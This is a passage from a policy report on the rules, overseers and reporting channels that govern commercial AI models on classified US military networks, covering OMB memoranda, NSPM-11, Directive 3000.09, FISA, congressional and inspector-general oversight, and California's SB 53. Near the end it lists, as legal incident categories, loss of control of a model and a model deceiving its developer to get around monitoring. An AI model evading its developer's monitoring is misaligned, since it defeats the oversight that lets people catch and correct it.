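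The record contains much less about classified work. It includes no logs of prompts, no results from the Pentagon's tests of Claude and no account of how often the model made mistakes. Most of what it does contain became public because Anthropic had the money and a commercial reason to sue. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, so they have had no similar reason to describe under oath what they can see and control on its networks.

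## Government rules that apply inside classified systems

The two lawsuits over Claude concerned how the government may treat a supplier. Rules the executive branch writes for itself apply to the officials who use a model, so in principle they could govern a request to summarize Americans' records on a Secret network. But the most detailed federal rules on AI exempt classified systems, and in June 2026 President Trump rescinded the framework that had covered them.

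### The legal definition of a national security system

Under federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552), an information system that an agency or its contractor runs is a national security system if it meets any one of these tests:

- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security.
- It involves the command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
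- It is critical to carrying out military or intelligence missions directly, and is not a routine administrative system such as payroll or personnel management.
- The agency protects it at all times with the procedures for classified information.

The last test covers every classified enclave, whatever work officials do there. If a Pentagon office uses ChatGPT Mil on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform to rank civilian employees for promotion, that is probably routine administration, so the civilian AI rules apply. Those rules no longer apply if the office moves the ranking to the Secret network, because the exception for personnel systems applies only to the fifth test.

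Agencies generally decide for themselves which of their systems meet the definition. A Secret network clearly meets it. But on an unclassified platform with more than a million users, the definition could cover one person's work and not a colleague's.

### The budget office's two memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its main rules on AI in April 2025. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

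Three of its duties matter most to outsiders:

- **Inventories.** Agencies must list their uses of AI at least once a year and post a public version.
- **Impact assessments.** Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must write down the purpose, the quality of the data and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not work on the system must look for gaps, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
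- **Waivers.** An agency's chief AI officer can waive a duty for a particular system if the duty would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and renew the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

Publishing waivers was new in 2025, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices and has no waiver.

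None of this applies to AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System". Because the exemption depends on use, a single product can be covered in one office and exempt in another. The companion memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies how to buy AI, including how to track its performance and manage its risks. It also exempts AI that an agency acquires for use as a component of such a system, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The Biden administration's versions already had the same exclusion, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025).

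M-25-21 also has exemptions that depend on which agency uses the AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to inventory their AI uses on any network, classified or not. Intelligence agencies may also skip the practices for high-impact AI, although OMB encourages them to comply, but the Pentagon must follow them. An office that used GenAI.mil to rank employees for promotion would have to assess the system's impact first, because M-25-21 presumes that AI used for promotion decisions is high-impact. But the public would not find the system in any inventory. The military's own AI inventories are secret, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023.

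Secrecy is a good reason not to publish a list of what military intelligence does with AI, since a foreign government could learn a lot from it. It is a weaker reason to drop the impact assessment, which an agency could write, review and store on the classified network. OMB says in a footnote that "other policy" governs these systems, and cites the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's AI ethics principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The first two set out aims and principles and have no equivalent of M-25-21's published waivers.

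Even at civilian agencies, these duties depend on the executive branch policing itself. OMB checks compliance, agencies do not have to publish their impact assessments, and the memorandum creates no rights that the public can enforce. OMB can rewrite most of the memorandum without Congress. The inventory is harder to remove because Congress required it in the Advancing American AI Act.

### The 2024 framework and what replaced it

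For about 20 months, national security systems had AI rules of their own. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and the White House published a framework to go with it. The framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
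- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers
- remove the human from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

Other uses, such as labelling a person a suspected terrorist, counted as high-impact. Agencies had to assess the risks of these uses, test the systems, keep people in charge of them and list them in an annual inventory. Chief AI officers could waive the safeguards, and the inventory went to the president's national security adviser, not to the public. Courts could not enforce the framework, but an official who objected to a project could point to a specific written ban.

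That framework has almost certainly lapsed. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but that was the main guidance associated with the 2024 memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies the change by saying the Biden document was outdated and burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

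NSPM-11 has its own limits on use, but they are much more general. The version the White House published bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little because it covers only what the law or an agency's rules already forbid, whereas the 2024 ban on inferring political identity from biometric data applied even where no law prohibited the practice. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, concluded in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

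That criticism may be premature, because NSPM-11 also ordered more detailed rules. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems were to issue a policy for AI on these systems by early September, with "implementation and reporting requirements". The committee, an interagency body that sets security rules for these systems, was re-established by Trump in a separate policy that also made the NSA director their national manager, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026).

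The new AI policy should match M-25-21 as closely as is "appropriate". Taken seriously, that instruction could make impact assessments and controlled waivers mandatory inside classified enclaves, but the policy could be nearly empty if the drafters decided that little of M-25-21 was appropriate there. It is unclear whether they have finished the policy. NSPM-11 also set the same deadline for a classified annex, which the public could not read even if it exists.

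The memorandum does not specify who should receive reports under the new policy. It details only one reporting duty, which stays inside the executive branch. An agency that keeps working with a company despite the memorandum's rules on unreliable suppliers must explain the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Nobody outside the government can sue to enforce any part of NSPM-11, and the president can amend or revoke it on his own, as he did with the Biden memorandum.

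### Directive 3000.09 and the January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, are older and more specific. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It applies whether or not a weapon's software runs on a classified network.

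The directive is widely misunderstood as requiring a human operator in the loop. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote that no such requirement exists. He ran the Pentagon office that handled this policy when the department updated it in 2023, so his reading deserves more weight than the official's. The official may have been describing current practice, which the department could change without amending the directive.

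The directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgment but doesn't define "appropriate". Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Horowitz defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system, like today's precision-guided weapons, attacks targets that a person has chosen.

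Under those definitions, a language model that ranks possible targets for an officer probably does not trigger the senior review, because the model does not fire and the officer makes the selection, even if she accepts every recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that these definitions overlook the stage where the important decisions are now made. It would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Either change could bring some uses of commercial models under the directive. The CSIS approach would probably reach further, and could subject much ordinary intelligence software to weapons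 reviews.

Cyber operations are a clearer gap. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that Directive 3000.09 does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. Horowitz told the outlet that other policies covered them. A model that broke into a foreign military network without supervision would therefore need no review under the directive, even though language models are probably closer to doing this than to guiding a missile.

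The Pentagon enforces the directive itself and can waive parts of it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticized the updated version for continuing to allow waivers of some senior reviews. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but a legal review is still required. Congress has required the department to notify it of changes to the directive and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves. The department discloses much less to the public. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson asked about the reviews would not comment on "any particular weapon system".

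The directive's human-judgment rule seems to have survived Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, the source of the any-lawful-use order, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that the strategy had "apparently removed" it. In June the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which would have made little sense if its central rule had already gone, and the official who spoke to NOTUS treated the directive as still in force. The strategy probably changed priorities more than rules. It pushes officials to adopt AI quickly, so an official deciding how much human judgment is "appropriate" might require less.

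Of these documents, the strategy is the weakest constraint. Hegseth wrote it, enforces it and can replace it with another memo. It binds his department, but mostly to use more AI with fewer restrictions.

**The 2026 rewrite.** NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, in addition to the rewrite due in early September. Scharre, who led the drafting of the original directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2023 version was the first major update since 2012. An annual review could keep the definitions current, but it also gives each defence secretary a regular chance to loosen them.

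Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter to the Pentagon, saying it raised "serious questions" about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on those troops, and warned that an accident could lead allies to restrict US access to bases or airspace. By early December it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the new version.

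The department has continued to expand its use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, that aims to have a new command for drones and robots operating by October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the desired legislation.

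### Surveillance rules written before language models

The strongest rules that apply inside a classified enclave are those on Americans' data, because one of them is an act of Congress. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. Section 702, added later, lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, even when those foreigners are talking to Americans. The court approves the procedures for the whole programme. The president cannot waive the act by memorandum, and the government must report on its use to the court and to Congress.

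Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most intelligence collection that FISA does not cover. Each agency follows procedures that its head and the attorney general approve. The Pentagon's procedures, in DoD Manual 5240.01, limit when its intelligence staff may collect, keep, search and share information about US persons. Courts play almost no part in this system. The president can amend the order alone, and the agencies' own lawyers decide most doubtful cases.

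Neither set of rules has prevented mass surveillance. Laperruque lists three programmes under Executive Order 12333 that collected data on millions of people. Under FISA, the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. Agencies also rely on the executive order when they buy data from commercial brokers. These examples mostly predate current models and concern collection, but they show how much data an agency could give a model lawfully, or at least lawfully in the view of its own lawyers.

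The rules divide an agency's work into steps such as collecting, keeping, searching and sharing information. A language model makes a different step, reading what the agency already has, much less work. The limits on searching come closest to covering this step, but they fit some uses of a model better than others.

Suppose an analyst asks a model about an American professor, and the integrator's software searches a database of Section 702 intercepts for the professor's name. FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve such communications, so this is probably a query, and the agency must keep a record of the search term. Now suppose the analyst has already retrieved 5,000 intercepted messages from a foreign official and tells the model to profile every American mentioned in them. The result could reveal more about the professor than the first search did, but because nobody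 has searched for an American, it is unclear whether the government would treat any part of this process as a query about her.

An agency could close this gap in its own procedures, for example by requiring a log entry whenever a model produces a profile of a US person. It could also interpret the gap in its own favour and keep the interpretation secret. Laperruque cites Justice Department memos from 2001 that approved dragnet surveillance of Americans. The executive branch treated them as law for years before the department revoked them as unsound. In July, Warren asked the Pentagon whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data on US nationals or to choose which of them to watch.

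### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose two offices use identical copies of a model to summarize records about 10,000 Americans. A civilian benefits agency uses the summaries to decide whether disability payments should continue, a use that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact. A military intelligence office on a Secret network uses summaries of records it bought from a data broker to look for people linked to a foreign spy service. The table omits the AI policy and classified annex that NSPM-11 ordered because it is unclear whether either exists.

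| Duty | Benefits agency | Military intelligence office on a Secret network |
|---|---|---|
| List the use publicly | Yes, every year | No |
| Test the model first | Yes, in conditions that reflect real use | NSPM-11 requires testing in general terms; no public standard for this use |
| Assess the effect on people's privacy and rights | Yes, with a review by someone outside the project | Not under M-25-21; the 2024 framework's version has lapsed |
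| Justify any waiver | In writing, to OMB within 30 days, with a public summary | No waiver needed, because the duties do not apply |
| Stop if the safeguards are missing | Yes | Only if the use breaks another rule |
| Offer human review and an appeal | Yes, where appropriate | No; the people concerned will probably never know |
| Limit what happens to the data | Privacy Act and benefits law | Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual; FISA does not normally cover bought records |
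| Who can change the rules | OMB for most of them; Congress for the inventory and privacy law | The president, the defence secretary and the attorney general for most of them |

The civilian column lists formal duties, which an agency may carry out poorly. A benefits agency could write a careless impact assessment, and the reviewer would work for the same agency. But a claimant who loses her payments gets a letter, and she can appeal, hire a lawyer and ask how the agency reached its decision. Her complaint may uncover a bad model even if every internal check failed.

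An American whom the intelligence office wrongly links to a spy service gets no letter. She may lose a security clearance or face questions at an airport without learning that a model's summary was the cause. The exemption removes the internal checks, which matter more in her case because nobody outside is likely to notice the mistake.

The policy that NSPM-11 ordered could restore some of these safeguards. Testing, impact assessments, independent review and written waivers can all take place inside a classified enclave with cleared staff. Public inventories and appeals are much harder to provide there. An agency could still publish the number of high-impact uses and waivers without describing them, much as the government already publishes yearly statistics on FISA surveillance.

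## Congress, inspectors general and other overseers with clearances

The executive branch writes most of the rules that apply inside a classified enclave, so it matters who else can check whether officials follow them. Congress, inspectors general and some other overseers have cleared staff and a legal right to see secret records. In principle, they could ask for the log of an analyst's exchanges with a model, which neither the provider nor the press can do.

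None of these overseers appears to have published a review of a generative model on a classified network. Such a review would probably be classified too, so it is unclear whether any of them has done one. The table sets out what each body is allowed to see and what condition the body is in.

| Body | What it may see | Main limit | Condition after 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services committees | Pentagon programmes, through hearings, subpoenas and reports required by law | A single member cannot compel an answer | Working, with strained relations |
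| Intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, on which agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" | Agencies may hold back detail to protect sources and methods | Working |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records | Cannot sue for certain foreign intelligence records | Its head's 15-year term ended in December 2025 |
| Pentagon inspector general | All the department's records | The defence secretary can stop some inquiries | Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025 |
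| Intelligence community inspector general | Records of programmes under the Director of National Intelligence | The director can stop some inquiries | Working |
| Operational test office | Any Pentagon records its director considers necessary | Concentrates on weapons and other major programmes | Halved in 2025; further budget cut proposed |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agency records on counterterrorism, including classified ones | Needs three members to act as a board | One member in April 2026 |
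| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government files, and more if a judge orders it | Covers only surveillance under FISA | Eleven judges, whom the president cannot dismiss |

### What the committees can demand

Members of Congress have access to classified information because they hold elected office, and they do not undergo clearance investigations, though their aides need clearances. Agencies still apply the need-to-know rule, so a senator on the agriculture committee could not expect to read a targeting log.

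The intelligence committees have the broadest right to information. The National Security Act requires agencies to tell them about significant planned activities, significant failures and illegal conduct without being asked. But an agency's lawyers could decide that a new tool for summarizing intercepts is not a significant activity. The committees might then know that the agency uses Claude but not what analysts ask it to do.

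The armed services committees oversee the rest of the Pentagon, including the combatant commands. They write the annual defence authorization act, which they can use to punish a department that ignores their questions. They can also issue subpoenas, but normally need the chair's support or a committee vote to do so. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

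### Senator Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth about AI on classified networks three times in 2026. As a member of the minority party, she could request answers but could not compel them.

In a letter of 15 March, Warren (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that a classified review by the National Security Agency (NSA) had found security concerns with Grok that other models did not have. According to the same report, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos warning about Grok's safety and stepped down partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Warren asked the Pentagon to provide the xAI agreement, its communications with Elon Musk and the company, and a summary of the NSA's concerns by 30 March, and to say whether it had tested Grok at all.

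Warren sent a second letter, about the treatment of Anthropic, on 23 March. On 6 July she sent ten more questions, with answers due by 20 July. She requested the full contract terms for all eight companies and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them terms it refused to offer Anthropic. She also asked whether officials use AI at any stage of choosing targets, how they check the results, and how they compare the accuracy of different companies' models.

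The March letters had produced little by July, when she wrote that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond their "lawful operational use" standard, despite earlier requests from Congress. It is unclear whether the Pentagon answered the July letter.

In the NSA review, a cleared government body examined a commercial model and found problems, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so this was an internal check. Warren cited a newspaper for the review. She may also have had a classified briefing that she could not mention, but her request for a summary of the NSA's concerns suggests that she had not.

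Warren asked for unclassified answers "to the maximum extent practicable". The Pentagon could reasonably refuse to describe its targeting methods in a public letter, but that would not justify withholding the contracts from cleared committee staff.

### What the 2026 act requires

Congress gets more from the Pentagon when it puts a question into law. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions by the count of Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Many of them aim to speed up adoption. These are the ones most useful for oversight:

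| Section | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notify the defence committees of any waiver of the autonomous weapons directive, with the reasons, in unclassified form | Within 30 days of each waiver |
| 1513 | Write security requirements for AI systems and their suppliers, and update the committees | Update due 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Create one framework for assessing the department's AI models, and brief the committees on progress | Framework due 1 June 2027; major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |
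| 1534 | Set up a task force on isolated environments for trying out AI, and brief the committees | Briefing due 1 August 2026 |
| 1535 | Set up a senior committee on advanced AI, and report to Congress | Report due 31 January 2027 |
| 6603 | Apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies to public models in classified environments, and set testing standards | No date in the section |

Section 1533 comes closest to a general requirement to test the models officials use. Its framework must cover performance, testing procedures, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. But Congress set no minimum standard of performance, and the first assessments may not be finished until 2028, when the Pentagon will probably have replaced every model it uses today.

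The requirement to assess "major" systems also covers only those with at least 500 users a year in the department. By 2028, for example, the department would have to assess a chatbot that helps thousands of clerks write emails, but not a model that 40 officers on a Top Secret network use to rank targets. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people, and want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess those.

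Section 6603 is the only one of these provisions written specifically for commercial models in classified enclaves. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the Director of National Intelligence must apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to models "generally available to the public and hosted in classified environments". The intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards that are proportionate to risk and cover accuracy, safety and lawfulness, among other things. The officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before buying them.

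This could give cleared readers much of the evidence about testing that the public lacks. However, the section does not require anyone to send the test results to Congress, and it applies only to the intelligence agencies. A custom edition such as Claude Gov may not count as "generally available to the public", although the agencies' ordinary policies for AI they buy may cover it.

Getting the Pentagon to meet a requirement is also harder than passing one. The department had until 1 April 2026 to set up the senior committee under section 1535. Basumallik and colleagues report that, by 30 June, no public document showed whether it had done so, though the act does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked in March for a staff briefing on the plans. Although he focused on competition with China, his letter shows that interest in oversight extends beyond the administration's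 opponents.

### The 2027 bills

By December 2026 Congress was close to a final defence authorization act for fiscal 2027 but had not enacted it. The Senate's version stalled in July, when a vote to open debate failed by 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

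A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers, and includes the yearly intelligence authorization act as one of its nine divisions. The proposals below come from the earlier committee drafts, and the final act may change or omit them.

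The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a covered system, intervene and shut it down. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a database of failures and near misses.

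The draft's most valuable provision for overseers is a duty to keep records of "target selection data and logic". An inspector general who investigates a bad strike today may find that nobody turned on full logging. With these records, the inspector general could compare what the system recommended with what the commander did. The draft is weaker on surveillance, where other Democratic senators had proposed more specific protections.

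The House defence draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy. Basumallik and colleagues report that the new policy would need procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. An early subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee paired an AI incident reporting programme with a framework for deploying models faster.

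**The intelligence draft.** The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported on 20 May, contains the most direct proposals for classified networks:

- The Director of National Intelligence would review every intelligence workflow in which AI informs lethal targeting. A report to the intelligence committees would identify the tools, their degree of autonomy and whether a person must check their output.
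- Intelligence used for lethal targeting would carry a label showing which AI model contributed to it and how. The label would stay visible to everyone who later handled the material.
- Agencies would send the committees a classified report every 180 days on new uses of AI that they were considering for the coming year.
- When agencies review how AI agents get access to intelligence, they would have to check whether each action can be traced to a cleared person.

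Legislators would learn about risky uses from the 180-day reports before those uses begin, which is rare in this field. But the reports would cover plans, so an agency could describe a modest project and later use the model for something else. "Novel" uses include those that the executive branch's own policies define as high-impact. The executive branch could shorten the reports by narrowing its definition of "high-impact", although uses missing from an agency's existing AI inventory would still count as novel.

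### Inspectors general and the accountability office

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Pentagon's inspector general may examine all the department's records and could ask for a model's logs without a court order. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry into intelligence or operational plans if he decides that national security requires it, but he must explain the decision to Congress. The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the intelligence community's inspector general.

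President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. Inspectors general now have reason to worry about losing their jobs if they investigate a project the president favours.

Even so, the office kept examining powerful people. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over the messaging app Signal. The Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat had jointly requested the inquiry. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. If the same two senators asked how officers use AI to choose targets, the office could probably learn a great deal, even with limited help from the secretary.

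The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It has auditors with security clearances and can sue an agency for most records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies usually cooperate with GAO on management and spending but resist questions about how they collect and analyse intelligence.

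GAO may therefore be more useful for checking the contracts than for reading prompts. Without any new law, a committee could ask it to compare the classified agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, including the blacked-out "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's contract. GAO could then tell the public whether the agreements give anyone outside the chain of command a right to see usage records, if the Pentagon agreed that the answer was unclassified.

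### The test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a legal right to any Pentagon records the director considers necessary, and reports to Congress every year. The office's power comes largely from the fact that a major weapons programme cannot normally go into full production until the director has reported on tests in realistic conditions.

A commercial model may never reach that stage, because the Pentagon can buy it through a prototype agreement and add it to software that officers already use, without needing approval to start production. The director could still choose to examine the model, but the department would not have to wait for the result.

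The Senate's 2027 draft would partly address this problem by making the office responsible for checking that covered AI and autonomous systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments". However, the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. After that cut, the office could end up approving test plans the developers wrote.

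Congress has protected some of the people the office relies on. The 2026 act bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain "red teams", which attack systems to find weaknesses, without first sending Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House text of December 2026 also has a section on the test office's deputy directors and access to its annual reports.

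### The privacy board and the surveillance court

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to check whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It can see classified records and interview officials. It could examine a model that searches intercepted messages for terrorist suspects, but a model that picks military targets in a conventional war is probably outside its remit.

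The board has five seats. In January 2025 the administration fired the board's three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that a judge ruled two of the firings illegal in May 2025. But Williams was again the only member in April 2026. In *Watching the Watchers*, Travis LeBlanc, one of the members who sued, explained to Hendrix that a single member cannot issue board reports or guidance.

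The staff can still publish reports, and in 2026 they released one on Section 702, the FISA programme for targeting foreigners abroad. A spokesperson told Nextgov that the board had adopted rules for such reports in October 2024, when it still had a quorum (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, dismissed the report as the work of a former Trump appointee. Even if the analysis is sound, a report from a board with one remaining member is less persuasive than one that Democrats and Republicans have debated and signed.

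The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has kept its independence because its members are federal judges with life tenure whom the chief justice selects. The judges review the Section 702 procedures every year, and the government must report violations to them. A judge could refuse to approve the procedures until the government added rules for how a language model may search the data.

But the judges mostly hear only from the government, and depend on it to tell them that a model is involved. They also have no general authority over data that agencies buy from brokers or collect abroad under Executive Order 12333.

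### How someone inside can report misuse

Most of these bodies need a reason to start looking, and a person who has seen the misuse can give them one. Suppose one of OpenAI's cleared researchers sees a request to match protesters' names with their phone records, and secrecy law rules out telling anyone without a clearance. The protected routes depend on whom the researcher works with:

- **An ordinary military command.** Federal law protects a defence contractor's employees from reprisals if they report lawbreaking connected with the contract to an inspector general, a member of Congress, GAO or certain other officials. The classified details still have to go through a secure channel to a cleared person.
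- **An intelligence agency, such as the NSA.** The law for ordinary defence contractors does not apply. The researcher can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

Government employees have similar choices. Military personnel may go to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and civilian intelligence staff can use the urgent-concern procedure.

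These protections cover some kinds of misuse better than others. A researcher who reports an illegal search is fairly well protected. If the search is lawful but breaks one of OpenAI's red lines, it may be only a breach of contract, which the reprisal law does not clearly cover. A company's lawyers might also argue that the law, which refers to contracts and grants, does not apply to "other transactions" such as the July 2025 awards. The urgent-concern procedure excludes disagreements about policy.

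The procedure can also stall. If the inspector general does not find a complaint credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first get instructions on how to do so securely. A complaint filed in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, did not reach congressional leaders until February 2026. The employee's lawyer blamed Gabbard's office for holding up the instructions, and the office denied any wrongdoing. The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed letting employees go to the committees without the instructions if they do not arrive within seven days.

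Hegseth has discouraged reporting in the military. In September 2025 he told senior officers that he was changing the inspector general process and ending anonymous complaints. He argued that frivolous accusations were ruining careers, and some do. But an officer who suspects that a commander is misusing a model would have good reason to want anonymity, because only a few people may have had access to the log.

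### Whether classified oversight is enough

The case for relying on cleared overseers is that they can see important information without revealing it to an enemy. Committee staff can go to a secure room to read a list of the models that help choose targets, and Congress can cut off funding if it dislikes what it learns.

This kind of oversight has worked before. Government reviewers found that the FBI had improperly searched Section 702 data hundreds of thousands of times, and reported the searches to the surveillance court. The FBI tightened its procedures, and in 2024 Congress wrote further limits into law.

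The bulk collection of Americans' phone records is the best example of how cleared oversight can fail. The surveillance court approved it repeatedly, and the intelligence committees knew about it. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked it in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court, after hearing both sides in public, ruled that the law had never authorized it. The cleared overseers had access to the programme, but they had accepted the government's reading of the law without hearing a strong opponent.

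Toh and Ayoub argue that basic facts about military AI, including which systems the Pentagon adopts and whether they work, are often hidden from Congress as well as the public. They also question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor companies' proprietary systems. A committee with three cleared aides cannot read millions of prompts, so it would depend on summaries from the agency it was checking. In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which urged Congress to put limits in the 2027 act. Those limits would give overseers a definite rule to check compliance against.

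Classified oversight could be enough for many questions if overseers regularly used the access they have, but outsiders have little evidence that they do. The committees could provide some evidence without revealing secrets by reporting publicly each year how many classified AI systems their staff had examined, whether the staff had seen complete logs and whether any agency had refused a request.

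## Incident reports, company disclosures and public records

Cleared overseers may learn of a failure inside a classified enclave but never be allowed to disclose it. Everyone else depends on reports that companies must file or choose to publish, and on records available from the government.

Suppose an officer at a combatant command asks a model on the Secret network for the coordinates of an enemy fuel depot, which appear in a dozen field reports. The model swaps two digits. Neither the officer nor the person who approves the strike notices, and a missile hits a market several kilometres away, killing 60 people. Investigators at the command trace the mistake to the model. This case is a useful test of each reporting channel because it is serious, easy to explain and entirely classified.

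### California's and New York's incident laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer's later fine-tuning counts towards that total, so a government edition of a covered model is covered too. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

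Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

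The false coordinates fit none of these. The model gave a wrong answer and people acted on it, but nobody tampered with the model or lost control of it. The 60 deaths pass the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident. But an incident counts as a catastrophe only if the model also gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user, and this model did none of those things.

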